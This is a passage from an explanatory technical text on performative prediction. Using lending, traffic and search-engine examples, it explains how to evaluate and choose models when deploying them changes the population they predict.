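Testing θ itself on a small group would make φ equal to θ, but the group might respond differently from everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues find that in the worst case, the sample acts to make the predictions come true and the population acts to make them false. In their example, a navigation company tests a model on San Francisco drivers who trust the app and act so that its predictions come true, then releases it to drivers across the Bay Area who do the opposite. If the coin's coefficient were 0.2 in the test group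 and −0.2 in the population, the model θ = 0.2 would have a risk of 0.194 in the test and 0.226 after the release (own calculation).

### When the population responds only weakly

Many models probably have little influence on the people they describe, which makes the second term of the bound small. The holdout method is then still defensible, and the bound limits how much error that influence can add. With ε = 0.02 instead of 0.2, the bound on the difference for θ = 0.2 is 0.004, and the actual difference is 0.0016. A lender that tolerates an error of 5 percentage points can ignore a difference this small.

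Ranking similar models requires more precision. On the old loans, θ = 0.2 beats θ = 0.25 by only 0.0025, and the order reverses once ε exceeds about 0.056. But such a mistake adds little risk. At ε = 0.06, the lender would pick a model whose performative risk is 0.0002 higher than the other's (own calculations).

If every estimate is within e of the model's performative risk, the model with the lowest estimate has a performative risk at most 2e above that of the best candidate. The factor of 2 arises because the estimates for the chosen model and the best candidate can each be wrong by e, in opposite directions. Here e is the sum of τ and the largest value of L_zε‖θ − φ‖ among the candidates. For models between 0 and 1/3 and ε = 0.02, the population's response therefore contributes at most 0.013 to the lender's 2e bound (own calculation).

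Establishing that ε is small is difficult. The three cases at the end of the previous section showed that loans made under φ alone are compatible with any value of ε. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's upper bound on the risk of an undeployed model assumes that ε is known.

A value of ε can also become outdated. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest thinking of ε for a traffic app as proportional to its number of users. If so, an estimate made when 1% of drivers used the app would be a hundred times too low once all of them did.

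### Why this is harder than ordinary distribution shift

The difference between D(φ) and D(θ) is a distribution shift, which people who maintain models may find familiar. Populations change all the time, and the usual response is to collect new data. But new data can achieve less when the population depends on the model.

After a recession, one new holdout set is enough to evaluate all the candidate models, and Theorem 25 applies again with D as the new population. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the population does not respond to the model. A single deployment then samples the same population that every other model would face, so sampling error is the only remaining uncertainty.

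If the population depends on the model, each new holdout set gives the performative risk of only one model. Each row of the next table shows the risks of the three candidates, measured on an unlimited holdout set from one population. The performative risks are in bold (own calculations).

| Holdout loans from | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(0) | 0.2100 | 0.2125 | 0.2278 |
| D(0.2) | **0.1940** | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
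| D(0.25) | 0.1900 | **0.1875** | 0.1944 |
| D(1/3) | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | **0.1833** |

A lender that wants to compare the bold figures has to take each one from a different row. The model θ = 1/3 has the lowest performative risk of the three, but it is not the best in any row. Even on the loans made under θ = 1/3, θ = 0.25 does better and θ = 0.2 does equally well.

Without further knowledge of the distribution map, a lender must therefore deploy each of its k candidate models long enough for borrowers to respond. It also cannot collect the data before deployment. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate the travel times a traffic forecast will cause without releasing the forecast.

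Drift caused by a model is easy to mistake for outside drift. Perdomo and colleagues took a published table of applications where practitioners deal with concept drift and marked those where predictions would naturally cause it. These include fraud detection, where criminals adapt to the system that catches them, and forecasts of where crimes will occur. Police patrol the predicted places more, which deters crime there and changes the data for the next forecast. Someone who treated this as outside drift would compare all candidate models on one new holdout set, even though that set reflects only the response to the current model.

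### Overfitting and population response together

Since either assumption behind a holdout test can fail without the other, there are four possible combinations. The table gives an example of each.

| | Population is the same for every model | Population depends on the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model chosen without the test data | A digit recogniser that researchers test once on new images. Only sampling error remains. | A traffic forecast that a company tests once on last month's trips. Drivers then change their routes. |
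| Model chosen with the test data | The simulated analyst of Dwork and colleagues, whose classifier scored over 63% although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevents this. | A fraud filter that a bank tunes for many rounds on last year's transactions. Thresholdout prevents the overfitting, but criminals still adapt to the filter. |

When both problems occur, they can partly cancel. Overfitting makes a model look better than it is on the old population, and a self-fulfilling response can make it more accurate on the new one. Suppose overfitting lowered the reported risk of θ = 0.2 from 0.210 to 0.194. The reported risk would then equal the performative risk, and a lender that compared the two after deployment would conclude that its testing was sound. If the lender switched to Thresholdout, the reported risk would return to about 0.210 and become a worse forecast of the risk after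 deployment.

This does not justify overfitting, because the sizes of the two errors are unrelated. But it does mean that a good match between test results and later performance is weak evidence that either assumption holds. If a model does worse in use than in testing, the lender cannot tell from this alone whether the model had overfitted or borrowers had responded to it. If the lender still has fresh loans made under φ, it can test the model on those. A poor result indicates overfitting, because those borrowers never responded to θ.

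### When a stronger search widens the gap

The number of questions that a lender asks Thresholdout affects only τ. The second term depends on ‖θ − φ‖, the distance between the lender's final model θ and φ. This distance stays small even after a million questions if they are all about slight modifications of φ, but it can become large after one question about a very different model.

A search can go too far in the coin example with easier terms for risky applicants, where the coefficient is −0.2. The lender has unlimited holdout loans from D(0), considers every model from 0 up to some limit, and picks the one with the best holdout result (own calculations).

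| Largest θ considered | Chosen θ | Holdout result | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2325 | 0.2335 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2200 | 0.2240 |
| 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.2133 | 0.2214 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2100 | 0.2260 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.2100 | 0.2260 |

At first, a wider search lowers both the holdout result and the performative risk, although the gap between them grows. The performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.143. If the lender extends the search to 0.20, the holdout result continues to improve but the model gets worse in use. As the search moves away from φ, the models fit the old borrowers better, but the new borrowers become less like the old ones. This is not overfitting, since the lender has unlimited data and every holdout result is exact.

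Beyond 0.20, more search does not widen the gap, because the lender has already found the best model for D(0).

The holdout result can equal the performative risk if the lender starts from a stable model. With a coefficient of −0.2, the stable model is θ = 1/6. An unlimited search on loans made under that model returns 1/6 again, and the holdout result of 0.2222 is exactly the performative risk (own calculation). The lender would have an accurate risk figure, but the model would be slightly worse than the optimal one.

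A search can also move far from φ without applicants responding. In the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants respond only to the weights of the three strategic features. If the lender changes only the other seven weights, for example the one for age, ‖θ − φ‖ can grow large while every applicant's record stays as it was under φ. The two-term bound then allows for a large error, even though the second error is zero.

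## Ways to estimate performance when the population responds

To estimate the performative risk of a new model θ, a lender has to observe or infer the population D(θ). It can deploy θ and test it on the loans that follow. It can also infer D(θ) from existing loans if it assumes that similar models produce similar populations or that borrowers respond according to a formula. If it made some past decisions at random, it can reweight the records of those decisions to estimate how a different rule would have performed.

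### Fresh test data after each deployment

The most direct method is to deploy each candidate model, wait for borrowers to respond and calculate the model's average loss on the new loans. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that this average is an unbiased estimate of PR(θ), because the loans come from D(θ). The lender does not have to assume anything about how the populations that result from different models are related.

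To measure each model on the population it produces, a lender has to deploy every model. Suppose the lender wants to estimate the risk of each of 100 models to within 0.02, with 95% probability that all the estimates are that accurate. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this takes ln(2 × 100/0.05)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 10,400 cases. On a fixed population, the same 10,400 cases can be used to evaluate all 100 models. If each model has its own population, the lender needs 100 deployments and about 1.04 million cases (own calculation). At one deployment a year, the comparison would take a century, and the lender would have to use its worst models on real borrowers for as long as its best.

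A lender could save time by using different models in different regions at once. This works only if borrowers don't react to the models used in other regions, and the regions are similar enough that any difference in risk comes from the models.

A reusable holdout still works within one deployment, because the population stays D(φ) while φ is in use. After the next deployment, the lender needs a new holdout set with a new budget. Testing θ on new loans also protects against overfitting between rounds, because those loans did not exist when the lender chose θ.

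The method fails if the lender measures too early or if earlier models still affect borrowers. Suppose that in the coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, borrowers respond half to the current model and half to the one from the previous period. The lender switches from φ = 0 to θ = 1/3 for one period, then to θ = 0.2 for one period. It measures a risk of 0.206 for θ = 1/3 and 0.189 for θ = 0.2, so it prefers θ = 0.2. If it had kept each model for a second period, it would have measured 0.183 and 0.194 and preferred θ = 1/3 (own calculation).

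### Performative confidence bounds

The lender can manage with fewer deployments if similar models produce similar populations. By the two-term bound of the previous section, loans made under φ determine PR(θ) to within L_zε‖θ − φ‖, apart from sampling error. Jagadeesan and colleagues combine the bounds from all the models that the lender has deployed:

max [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − L_zε‖θ − φ‖] ≤ PR(θ) ≤ min [Risk(θ, D(φ)) + L_zε‖θ − φ‖],

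where the maximum and the minimum run over the deployed models φ. They call these performative confidence bounds. If the lower bound for one model is higher than the upper bound for another, the first cannot be optimal, and the lender can discard it without ever deploying it.

In the coin example, L_zε is 0.2. Suppose θ may lie between 0 and 0.5 and the lender deploys the stable model, θ = 0.25, whose risk is 0.1875. The lower bound on risk exceeds 0.1875 for every θ below 0.05 or above 0.45, so one deployment rules out those models. If the lender then deploys θ = 1/3 and finds a risk of 0.1833, only the models from about 0.07 to 0.23 and from about 0.27 to 0.40 remain (own calculation).

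The full algorithm works in phases:

1. It sets a tolerance, which starts at 1 and halves with each phase. It then picks a set of models such that every remaining candidate is within a distance of tolerance/(L_zε) of one of them.
2. It deploys a model from this set long enough to estimate the risk of all candidates on the resulting population to within the tolerance.
3. It updates the bounds and discards the candidates that cannot be optimal. It also cancels any planned deployment that has no remaining candidate nearby.
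4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has deployed or cancelled every model in the set, and then starts the next phase.

Step 2 uses one sample to evaluate every candidate model at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues keep the estimates reliable by collecting more cases for more flexible classes of models, instead of using a reusable holdout.

They measure the cost of the search by its performative regret, the sum of PR(φ_t) − min PR over H deployments. Unlike the regret in Farina and Perdomo's theorem, it compares the deployed models with the optimal model on its own population, which the lender may never see. Up to constants and logarithms, it grows no faster than

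√H + (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)) · H^((d+1)/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of nearly optimal models that must be told apart grows as the search becomes finer. It is at most the number of parameters, and is smaller if the risk rises steeply around the optimum. The second term, averaged over all deployments, shrinks like H^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it takes 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and 4,096 times as many if d is 10 (own calculation).

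If the population does not respond, only the √H term remains. A standard bandit algorithm, which uses only the measured risk of each deployed model, would still have the slower rate, with L_θ + L_zε in place of L_zε. The result does not require convexity, so it covers cases where small improvements lead to the wrong model.

The number of deployments needed still grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose L_zε is 0.1 and the lender tolerates an error of 0.02, ignoring sampling error. One deployment then gives usable estimates for all models within a distance of 0.2. If the model has a single parameter between 0 and 1, three deployments, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, cover the whole range. With ten such parameters, using the same three values for each gives 3^10 = 59,049 models. Even these would leave large gaps, because the distance between two models combines the differences in all ten parameters.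 Covering every model would take at least 3.8 million deployments (own calculation, comparing volumes). Discarding poor regions of models early reduces the number, but Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, consider the approach appropriate only where one can deploy many models in sequence.

The bounds also require the lender to know ε. If it believed that ε was 0.05 in the coin example, then after deploying 0.25 it would permanently discard every model more than 0.05 away, including the optimal model, 1/3. By deploying several models, the lender can discover that its ε is too small if two of the resulting populations are further apart than that ε allows. But it can't confirm that ε is large enough, however many models it deploys, because the population may change sharply somewhere between the models it has tried.

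### Modelling the response

A formula for how the population responds can replace most of these deployments. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, study location families, in which the model shifts every case by an amount that is linear in its parameters:

z = z₀ + Mθ.

Here z₀ is a case from a base population and M is an unknown matrix. Applicants in the credit simulator behave this way, reducing their credit lines in proportion to the model's weight on that feature. In the first of two stages, the lender deploys n randomly chosen models, records one case under each and estimates M by least squares. It then deploys the model θ = 0 to collect n unshifted cases. The second stage needs no more deployments. For any θ, the lender adds the estimated Mθ to each unshifted case and calculates the average loss, then picks the θ with the lowest average loss.

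Deploying a new random model for each case would not suit a lender well. The lender could instead collect data on many loans under a few models. With ten parameters, it would need at least eleven deployments, one with θ = 0 and ten that vary the parameters in independent directions (own calculation), which is still far fewer than 3.8 million.

In the coin example, the formula gives a more precise estimate than the performative confidence bounds. Suppose the lender knows that the gap in default rates depends linearly on the model, deploys φ = 0 and φ = 0.5, and collects 2,500 loans under each. It can then estimate the performative risk of θ = 1/3, which it has never deployed, as 0.183, with a margin of about 0.008 (two standard deviations). The performative confidence bounds from the same two populations only place the risk between 0.161 and 0.194, even without sampling error (own calculation).

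Searching for the best θ in the second stage is easy if the performative risk is convex, because a convex function has no misleading local minimum. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the populations meet a further condition. The population of a model between two others must never be harder to predict than the corresponding mixture of their populations. The coin example meets this condition, and its limit on ε is 1/2, which matches the earlier finding that its performative risk is an upward-opening parabola below that value. In some location families, the performative risk is convex however strongly the population responds.

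To get within Δ of the lowest performative risk, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ cases, where d here is the number of parameters and each case has about as many entries. Methods that treat the performative risk as a black box and try small random changes need about d²/Δ² cases. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 cases for the two-stage method and a million for the black-box methods (own calculation, ignoring constants). In the credit simulator with a weak response, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand cases, while the black-box method had not fully converged after a million. However, this test favors the two-stage method because the simulated applicants shift their records linearly by design.

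If the lender knows M, it can even use its old holdout loans. A case z from D(φ) becomes a case from D(θ) when the lender adds M(θ − φ) to it, so

PR(θ) = E[loss(θ; z + M(θ − φ))], where z comes from D(φ).

For example, if applicants lower their credit lines by 0.5 times the model's weight, raising the weight from 0.8 to 1.0 would lower everyone's credit lines by a further 0.1 standard deviations. The expression inside the brackets depends only on an old case and on θ, so its average can be estimated from a fixed population. Thresholdout can do this with its full guarantee if the loss lies between 0 and 1, but the result estimates the real PR(θ) only if M is right.

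Cyffers and colleagues extend this idea to other transformations. Their method requires the transformation, but not a formula for the population itself. In their main application, only people in the unfavoured class, such as applicants who would default, change their records. They point out that anyone who estimates such an effect has data only for models already deployed and must extrapolate to other models.

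### When the response model is wrong

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that estimating a formula from samples adds an error of its own. The formula may also have the wrong shape, in which case more data will not correct it. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, separate the two errors. The lender chooses a family of possible distribution maps, fits the one that best matches its deployments and picks the model with the lowest risk under the fitted map. They prove that

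PR(chosen model) − PR(optimal model) ≤ 2 · (misspecification error + statistical error).

The statistical error is the largest difference, over all θ, between the risk under the fitted map and the risk under the map the lender would fit with unlimited data. It shrinks about as fast as 1/√n. The misspecification error is the largest difference between the risk under the unlimited-data map and the true performative risk, and collecting more data does not change it.

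In one example, all but a share p of applicants behave as assumed, and the rest may do anything. If p is 5% and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the misspecification error is at most 0.05, so with unlimited data the chosen model is at most 0.10 worse than the optimum (own calculation).

Another of their examples is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction θ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the forecaster assumes 0.5 + bθ and estimates b from predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the estimate of b is 0.25, and the forecaster chooses θ = 0.75. The true optimum is θ = 1, which has a performative risk of 0.200, compared with 0.219 at θ = 0.75 (own calculations).

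A test after deployment would not reveal the mistake. At θ = 0.75, the fitted and true formulas both give a 68.75% chance of heads, so the forecaster finds exactly the risk it expected. The formulas disagree at θ = 1, but the fitted one predicts a risk of 0.250 there, so a forecaster who trusted it would see no reason to try that value.

A wrong formula can also do almost no harm. If the coefficient of θ² is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the forecaster chooses 0.635, and the true optimum is 0.634 (own calculation). In Lin and Zrnic's simulations with a wrong response model, the risk of the plug-in method quickly settled somewhat above the minimum, while a black-box method approached the minimum only slowly. A lender with limited data can therefore do better with a wrong formula than with none. Lin and Zrnic warn that their approach may be of limited use to someone who knows very little about the true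 response, and that a coarse model can misrepresent some demographic groups.

### Confidence intervals

For a model already in use, the lender can calculate an ordinary confidence interval from new loans. An interval for the optimal model is harder to interpret because it usually describes the best model under a fitted formula for how the population responds. With 10,000 observations in the coin example above, a 95% interval for the best prediction would run from about 0.72 to 0.78 (own calculation). More data would narrow it around 0.75, although the true optimum is 1.

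*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between this target (the optimum of the fitted risk) and the optimum of the true risk. The bound depends on the misspecification and holds if at least one of the two risks is strongly convex. If the assumed family contains the true map, both the misspecification and the distance are zero. The paper recommends assuming that the fitted risk is strongly convex, since the true map is typically unknown.

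It also considers a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ and θ², while the assumed formula contains only θ. The deployed models are spread evenly from −1 to 1, which makes θ and θ² uncorrelated, so least squares recovers the linear effect and misses the quadratic one completely (own calculation). The estimated coefficient may still look very precise. To detect the problem, the lender would have to check whether the fitted formula's errors follow a pattern across deployments.

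Some generalisation bounds don't need a formula for how the population responds, but these bounds are often wide, like the one Rodemann and colleagues calculated for German job seekers.

### Randomised decisions and outcome performativity

Under outcome performativity, where a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it concerns, a lender can test many rules without deploying each one. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) uses a function p(x, a), the probability that a person with record x has the outcome y = 1 after decision a. A lender who knew p could calculate the performative risk of any rule by averaging the expected loss from the rule's decisions over all the records.

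The lender can learn about p from a randomised trial, in which it makes each decision at random and records the outcome. Kim and Perdomo prove that the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, though it also depends on the number of possible decisions and the required accuracy. They make no assumption about how strongly or in what form decisions affect outcomes, which the methods based on a small ε or a linear shift do.

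Fitting p directly is the obvious way to use such data, but it can fail badly. In Kim and Perdomo's example, x and a each take the values −1 and 1, and the probability that y = 1 is 1/2 + cxa. With c = 0.3, y = 1 in 80% of cases when the decision matches the record and in 20% when it doesn't. A logistic regression with separate terms for x and a estimates no effect for either, because each on its own is uncorrelated with the outcome. It predicts 50% for everyone, so all rules look equally good.

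Their algorithm therefore learns p only approximately. It looks for a rule whose average loss under the current estimate of p differs from its average loss in the trial, corrects the estimate, and repeats this until it finds no such rule. The final estimate may be wrong about many individuals, but it gives an accurate average loss for every rule in the chosen class. The guarantee can also cover outside changes in who applies, such as an influx of applicants with little credit history, if the lender specifies the possible changes during training.

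### Reweighting a randomised log

For a rule that the lender already has in mind, it does not need to estimate p at all. Suppose it has kept a log in which it chose action a for an applicant with record x with known probability π₀(a | x). A new policy π would choose that action with probability π(a | x). If the outcome depends only on x and a, the risk of the new policy is

Risk(π) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a | x) · E(loss | x, a) ].

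Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

Risk(π) = E_log [ w · loss ], where w = π(a | x)/π₀(a | x).

The average on the right is taken over the log, which comes from one fixed population of records, actions and outcomes. The policy π affects only the weight, so the risk of a policy that nobody has deployed can be estimated from existing data.

The lender with the higher interest rate for flagged applicants can serve as an example. Suppose it had flagged 10,000 applicants by coin toss and charged the high rate to those it flagged. Of these applicants, 2,000 belong to the group that its model considers risky. In this group, 75% default at the high rate and 60% at the normal one, while in the other group 5% default at the normal rate. To evaluate the rule that flags exactly the risky group, the lender keeps the cases in which the coin agreed with the rule:

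- Of 1,000 risky applicants whom it flagged, 250 repaid, so the flag was wrong.
- Of 4,000 other applicants whom it did not flag, 200 defaulted, so the missing flag was wrong.

The coin had a probability of 1/2, so each of these cases has a weight of 2, and the others have a weight of 0. The estimate of the rule's performative risk is 2 × 450/10,000 = 9%, compared with 12% when estimated from the old holdout loans. The estimate from the same log for a rule that flags nobody is 16% (own calculations).

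Thresholdout can also protect such a log from adaptive choice. Its questions must have values between 0 and 1, so the lender divides w · loss by the largest possible weight W. An error of τ in the risk then corresponds to an error of τ/W in the rescaled question. The required number of cases grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so the lender needs W² times as many cases. The same factor applies to a list of rules fixed in advance. The table shows this increase when the log contains the rule's preferred action with the same probability for every applicant. The standard deviations assume a true risk of 12% (own calculations).

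| Probability of the action in the log | Weight | Standard deviation with 10,000 cases | Cases for 100 fixed rules, each to within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 points | 10,400 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 points | 41,500 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1.1 points | 1.04 million |
| 1/100 | 100 | 3.5 points | 104 million |

With a weight of 10, the guarantee requires as many cases as testing 100 models on separate populations, but only one randomised deployment. With a weight of 100, the lender can use only about 100 of 10,000 logged cases to evaluate the rule. The last column overstates how many cases are needed, because its bound uses only the maximum size of a single term. If each rule's risk is near 12%, a bound that also uses the variance would require about 525,000 cases in the last row instead of 104 million (own calculation).

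A lender can keep the weights small by randomising more evenly, but then more borrowers get an interest rate unrelated to their circumstances. If it randomises rarely, few borrowers get such a rate, but the lender learns little about rules that differ much from its current one.

Randomised data does not help if people respond to the policy as a whole. When the lender assigns the high rate by coin flip, applicants gain nothing by changing their records. Once it announces that it will use the number of credit lines, they may close some before applying. The distribution of x in the randomised log then differs from the one under the announced policy, and the weights do not fix this because they correct only for the choice of action. Kim and Perdomo say that outcome performativity does not capture strategic classification.

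Reweighting also fails when one person's outcome depends on the decisions made about others. Suppose a side road takes 15 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, and the main road always takes 30 minutes. A navigation service that sends half of the drivers down each road records 25 minutes on the side road. Reweighting this log would predict that sending everyone down the side road saves time, but the trip would then take 35 minutes (own calculation). To measure this effect, the service would have to vary the share of drivers on the side road from day to day, which means deploying each policy it wants to test.

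### When only accepted applicants have outcomes

A lender that approves every applicant above a cut-off and rejects the rest has no outcomes for the people it rejected. Their probability of approval under π₀ is zero, so the weight for a more generous rule is undefined.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that ignoring rejected applicants can lead retraining away from the best model, even when the population does not respond to it. In the paper's example, everyone would repay, 90% of applicants have x = −1, and 10% have x = 1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and a limit B, and the lender approves anyone with a prediction of at least 50%. For the full population, θ = 0 is best, because a larger θ makes predictions worse for the majority. But under any positive θ, the lender approves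 only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their loans leads to θ = B, as far as possible from the best model.

Testing on approved loans would hide the failure. With B = 3 and the logistic loss, the final model has an average loss of 0.05 on approved loans but 2.75 on all applicants. The model θ = 0 has a loss of 0.69 (own calculation).

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest bounding the missing outcomes. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lowest and a highest plausible probability of repayment and trains on a smooth upper bound of the resulting loss. For approved applicants, it uses the real outcome. If retraining with all outcomes known would converge, retraining on this objective stays within a fixed distance of the stable model, though it may not converge. The distance is smaller with fewer rejected applicants or narrower bounds.

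The lender can narrow the limits by comparing rejected applicants with similar people it approved under any earlier model. Suppose the probability of repayment depends only on an applicant's record and changes by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between records. If approved applicants with one record repay 60% of the time, a rejected applicant whose record is 0.5 away from it has a repayment probability between 52.5% and 67.5% (own calculation).

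The same limits are useful for evaluation. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, which used credit score data, the limits for rejected applicants narrowed to 16% and 24% on average, about 8 points apart. Suppose the lender rejects 40% of applicants and wants to know the error rate, across all applicants, of a model that predicts default for everyone rejected. If nothing is known about the rejected applicants' outcomes, the error rate is uncertain by 40 percentage points. With limits 8 points apart, it is uncertain by 3.2 points (own calculation).

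In that simulation, their method came closer to the stable model than any other method without access to all the outcomes. An estimator that combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes diverged, possibly because its assumptions do not hold under a strict cut-off. The main results assumed that the lender knew how fast repayment probabilities change between records. When Valdrighi and colleagues set this rate up to 50% too high or too low, the distance to the stable model ranged from 0.16 to 0.28, but the performative risk stayed at 0.336.

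Their guarantees apply to whole populations and do not account for sampling error. Under a strict cut-off, data from approved loans alone also cannot be used to estimate how fast repayment probabilities change among the people the lender rejects. In a further experiment, they estimated this rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random. If a lender gave every applicant some chance of joining such a group, everyone would also have the positive probability of approval that reweighting requires, but the lender would make some loans on which it expects to lose money.

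## Lower risk through steering the population

A model can have a low performative risk either because it predicts borrowers well or because it makes them easier to predict. So even if a lender could estimate every model's performative risk without error, it should not necessarily deploy the one with the lowest.

### Prediction error and outcome variance

The formula for the risk in the biased-coin example already separates the two. For a deployed model θ, it gives

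PR(θ) = (1/4 − m²) + (m − θ)².

The first term is the variance of the outcomes and the second is the squared prediction error. Because m = μ + εθ, the deployed model influences both, whereas on a fixed population no model can change the variance. The table shows both terms for μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 (own calculations).

| Deployed model | Outcome variance | Squared prediction error | Performative risk |
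|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

Of the three models, the optimal one predicts its own population worst. It has the lowest risk only because outcomes vary least under it. Compared with the stable model, it causes about 17 more defaults per 1,000 borrowers with little savings and 17 fewer per 1,000 other borrowers (own calculation). The overall default rate is the same under both models.

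The earlier variant with μ = 0 and ε = 0.6 is more extreme. The model with the highest performative risk predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, which is exactly right for the population it produces. The model with the lowest risk is off by 20 percentage points in both groups, but it turns two equally risky groups into one where 80% default and one where 20% do.

Judging models by prediction error alone would not solve the problem. The stable model in the table has no prediction error, but it too moved the groups apart, from default rates of 70% and 30% to 75% and 25%.

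### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two routes to low risk for any loss function. If φ is the model in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation always holds because the added and subtracted terms cancel. Learning means lowering Risk(θ, D(φ)), the risk on the population that already exists. Steering means making the difference in brackets negative by moving the population to one on which θ has lower risk.

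If φ is stable, no model has a lower risk than φ on D(φ), so any further improvement has to come from steering rather than learning. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the risk on the current loans from 0.1875 to 0.1944, and the borrowers' response then lowers it by 0.0111. Of this reduction, 0.0086 comes from less variable outcomes and 0.0025 from default rates moving towards the predictions (own calculations).

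Choosing the next model by holdout results does not reward steering, because a holdout result estimates only Risk(θ, D(φ)). If a lender instead deploys several models and keeps the one with the lowest risk on new loans, it does reward steering. But testing after deployment is also the most direct way to learn a model's performative risk.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes how a video platform might steer its creators and viewers. The platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, whose popularity is easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos, which would increase the time viewers spend on the platform.

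### How much power a firm has to steer

The same paper introduces a measure of how far a firm can move people. Let z(u) be the current data of a person u, such as their records and outcome, and let z_θ(u) be the data they would have if the firm deployed θ. The firm's performative power is

Power = max over θ of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_θ(u))],

where the investigator chooses the distance and the set of models or other actions open to the firm. The sensitivity ε measures movement per unit change in the parameters, so it depends on how one writes the model down. Performative power measures the largest total movement the firm can cause, and it doesn't require the firm's actions to have parameters.

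Suppose the lender in the coin example currently uses φ = 0 and could deploy any θ up to 0.5. At most, it can move the default rates from 70% and 30% to 80% and 20%. If the distance is 1 for a changed outcome and no more outcomes change than necessary, the lender's performative power is 0.1 (own calculation).

Performative power limits what a firm can gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best model for data collected under any earlier model has a performative risk at most 4L_z · Power above the minimum. When the power is zero, ordinary learning therefore does as well as any other method. The bound can be very loose when the power is positive. In the coin example it is 0.4, but the performative risk of θ = 0.2, the best model for the old loans, is only 0.011 above the minimum (own calculation).

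Competition can reduce this power. In a simple model of strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants spend no more on changing their records than a loan is worth to them beyond their best alternative. A monopolist can then induce large changes, and the largest if it can set a separate rule for each person. With two lenders, both lenders' power falls to zero in equilibrium if their loans are identical, applicants choose whichever lender offers them more, and neither lender will accept a loss.

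In another of their models, borrowers divide evenly among several lenders, and each lender minimises its own risk, taking into account its influence on borrowers. As the number of lenders grows, the model they all choose approaches the one that would be performatively stable for a monopolist. If the lenders collude, they choose the performatively optimal model. In the coin example, a single lender would choose θ = 1/3, two lenders would each choose 0.286 and ten would each choose 0.256, close to the stable value of 0.25 (own calculations). The monopolist has the lowest risk of these lenders and steers its borrowers the most.

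### Measuring the power of search engines

Performative power is the largest effect that any of the firm's actions can have, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) uses this to study how much a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results.

The question comes from an antitrust case. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company Alphabet 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price comparison service. Google had moved rival services down in its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

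Outside researchers cannot change Google's ranking algorithm, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that changed how the results appeared on the user's screen. For each search, it randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap the first result with the second or third, or combine such a swap with added advertisements or shopping boxes. Over five months, more than 80 people made about 57,000 everyday searches with the extension. Because the arrangements were assigned at random, differences in clicks between them are caused by the arrangements and not by what people were searching for.

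On Google, the first result lost 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place and more than 50% when it moved down two. When advertisements or shopping boxes were added as well, it lost 66%, averaged over queries where such elements naturally appear. Position had a larger effect on Bing, but the estimate is less precise because participants made few searches there. If clicks depended only on people's preferences, the order would have made no difference.

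Applying this to the antitrust case also requires knowing how much of a site's traffic passes through Google. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a thought experiment in which 80% of a site's visitors from search engines come through Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the average loss of clicks is 80% of the measured 66%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. Using the 42% loss from moving down one place without added boxes, the figure would be about 19% (own calculation).

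The volunteers may not be typical of all users, and the experiment counted clicks, which are a poor measure of whether people found what they needed. It also shows only that a search engine has this power, and a system trained to predict clicks might never learn to use it.

Steering can also make people's behaviour more uniform. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes another experiment with a browser extension. The extension replaced Firefox's new tab page and switched each participant between several versions of it in five-day blocks. Recommendations on the page strongly reduced exploratory browsing. A person who explores less is presumably easier to predict, although the experiment was not designed to measure this.

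### Which learning algorithms exploit the shifts they cause

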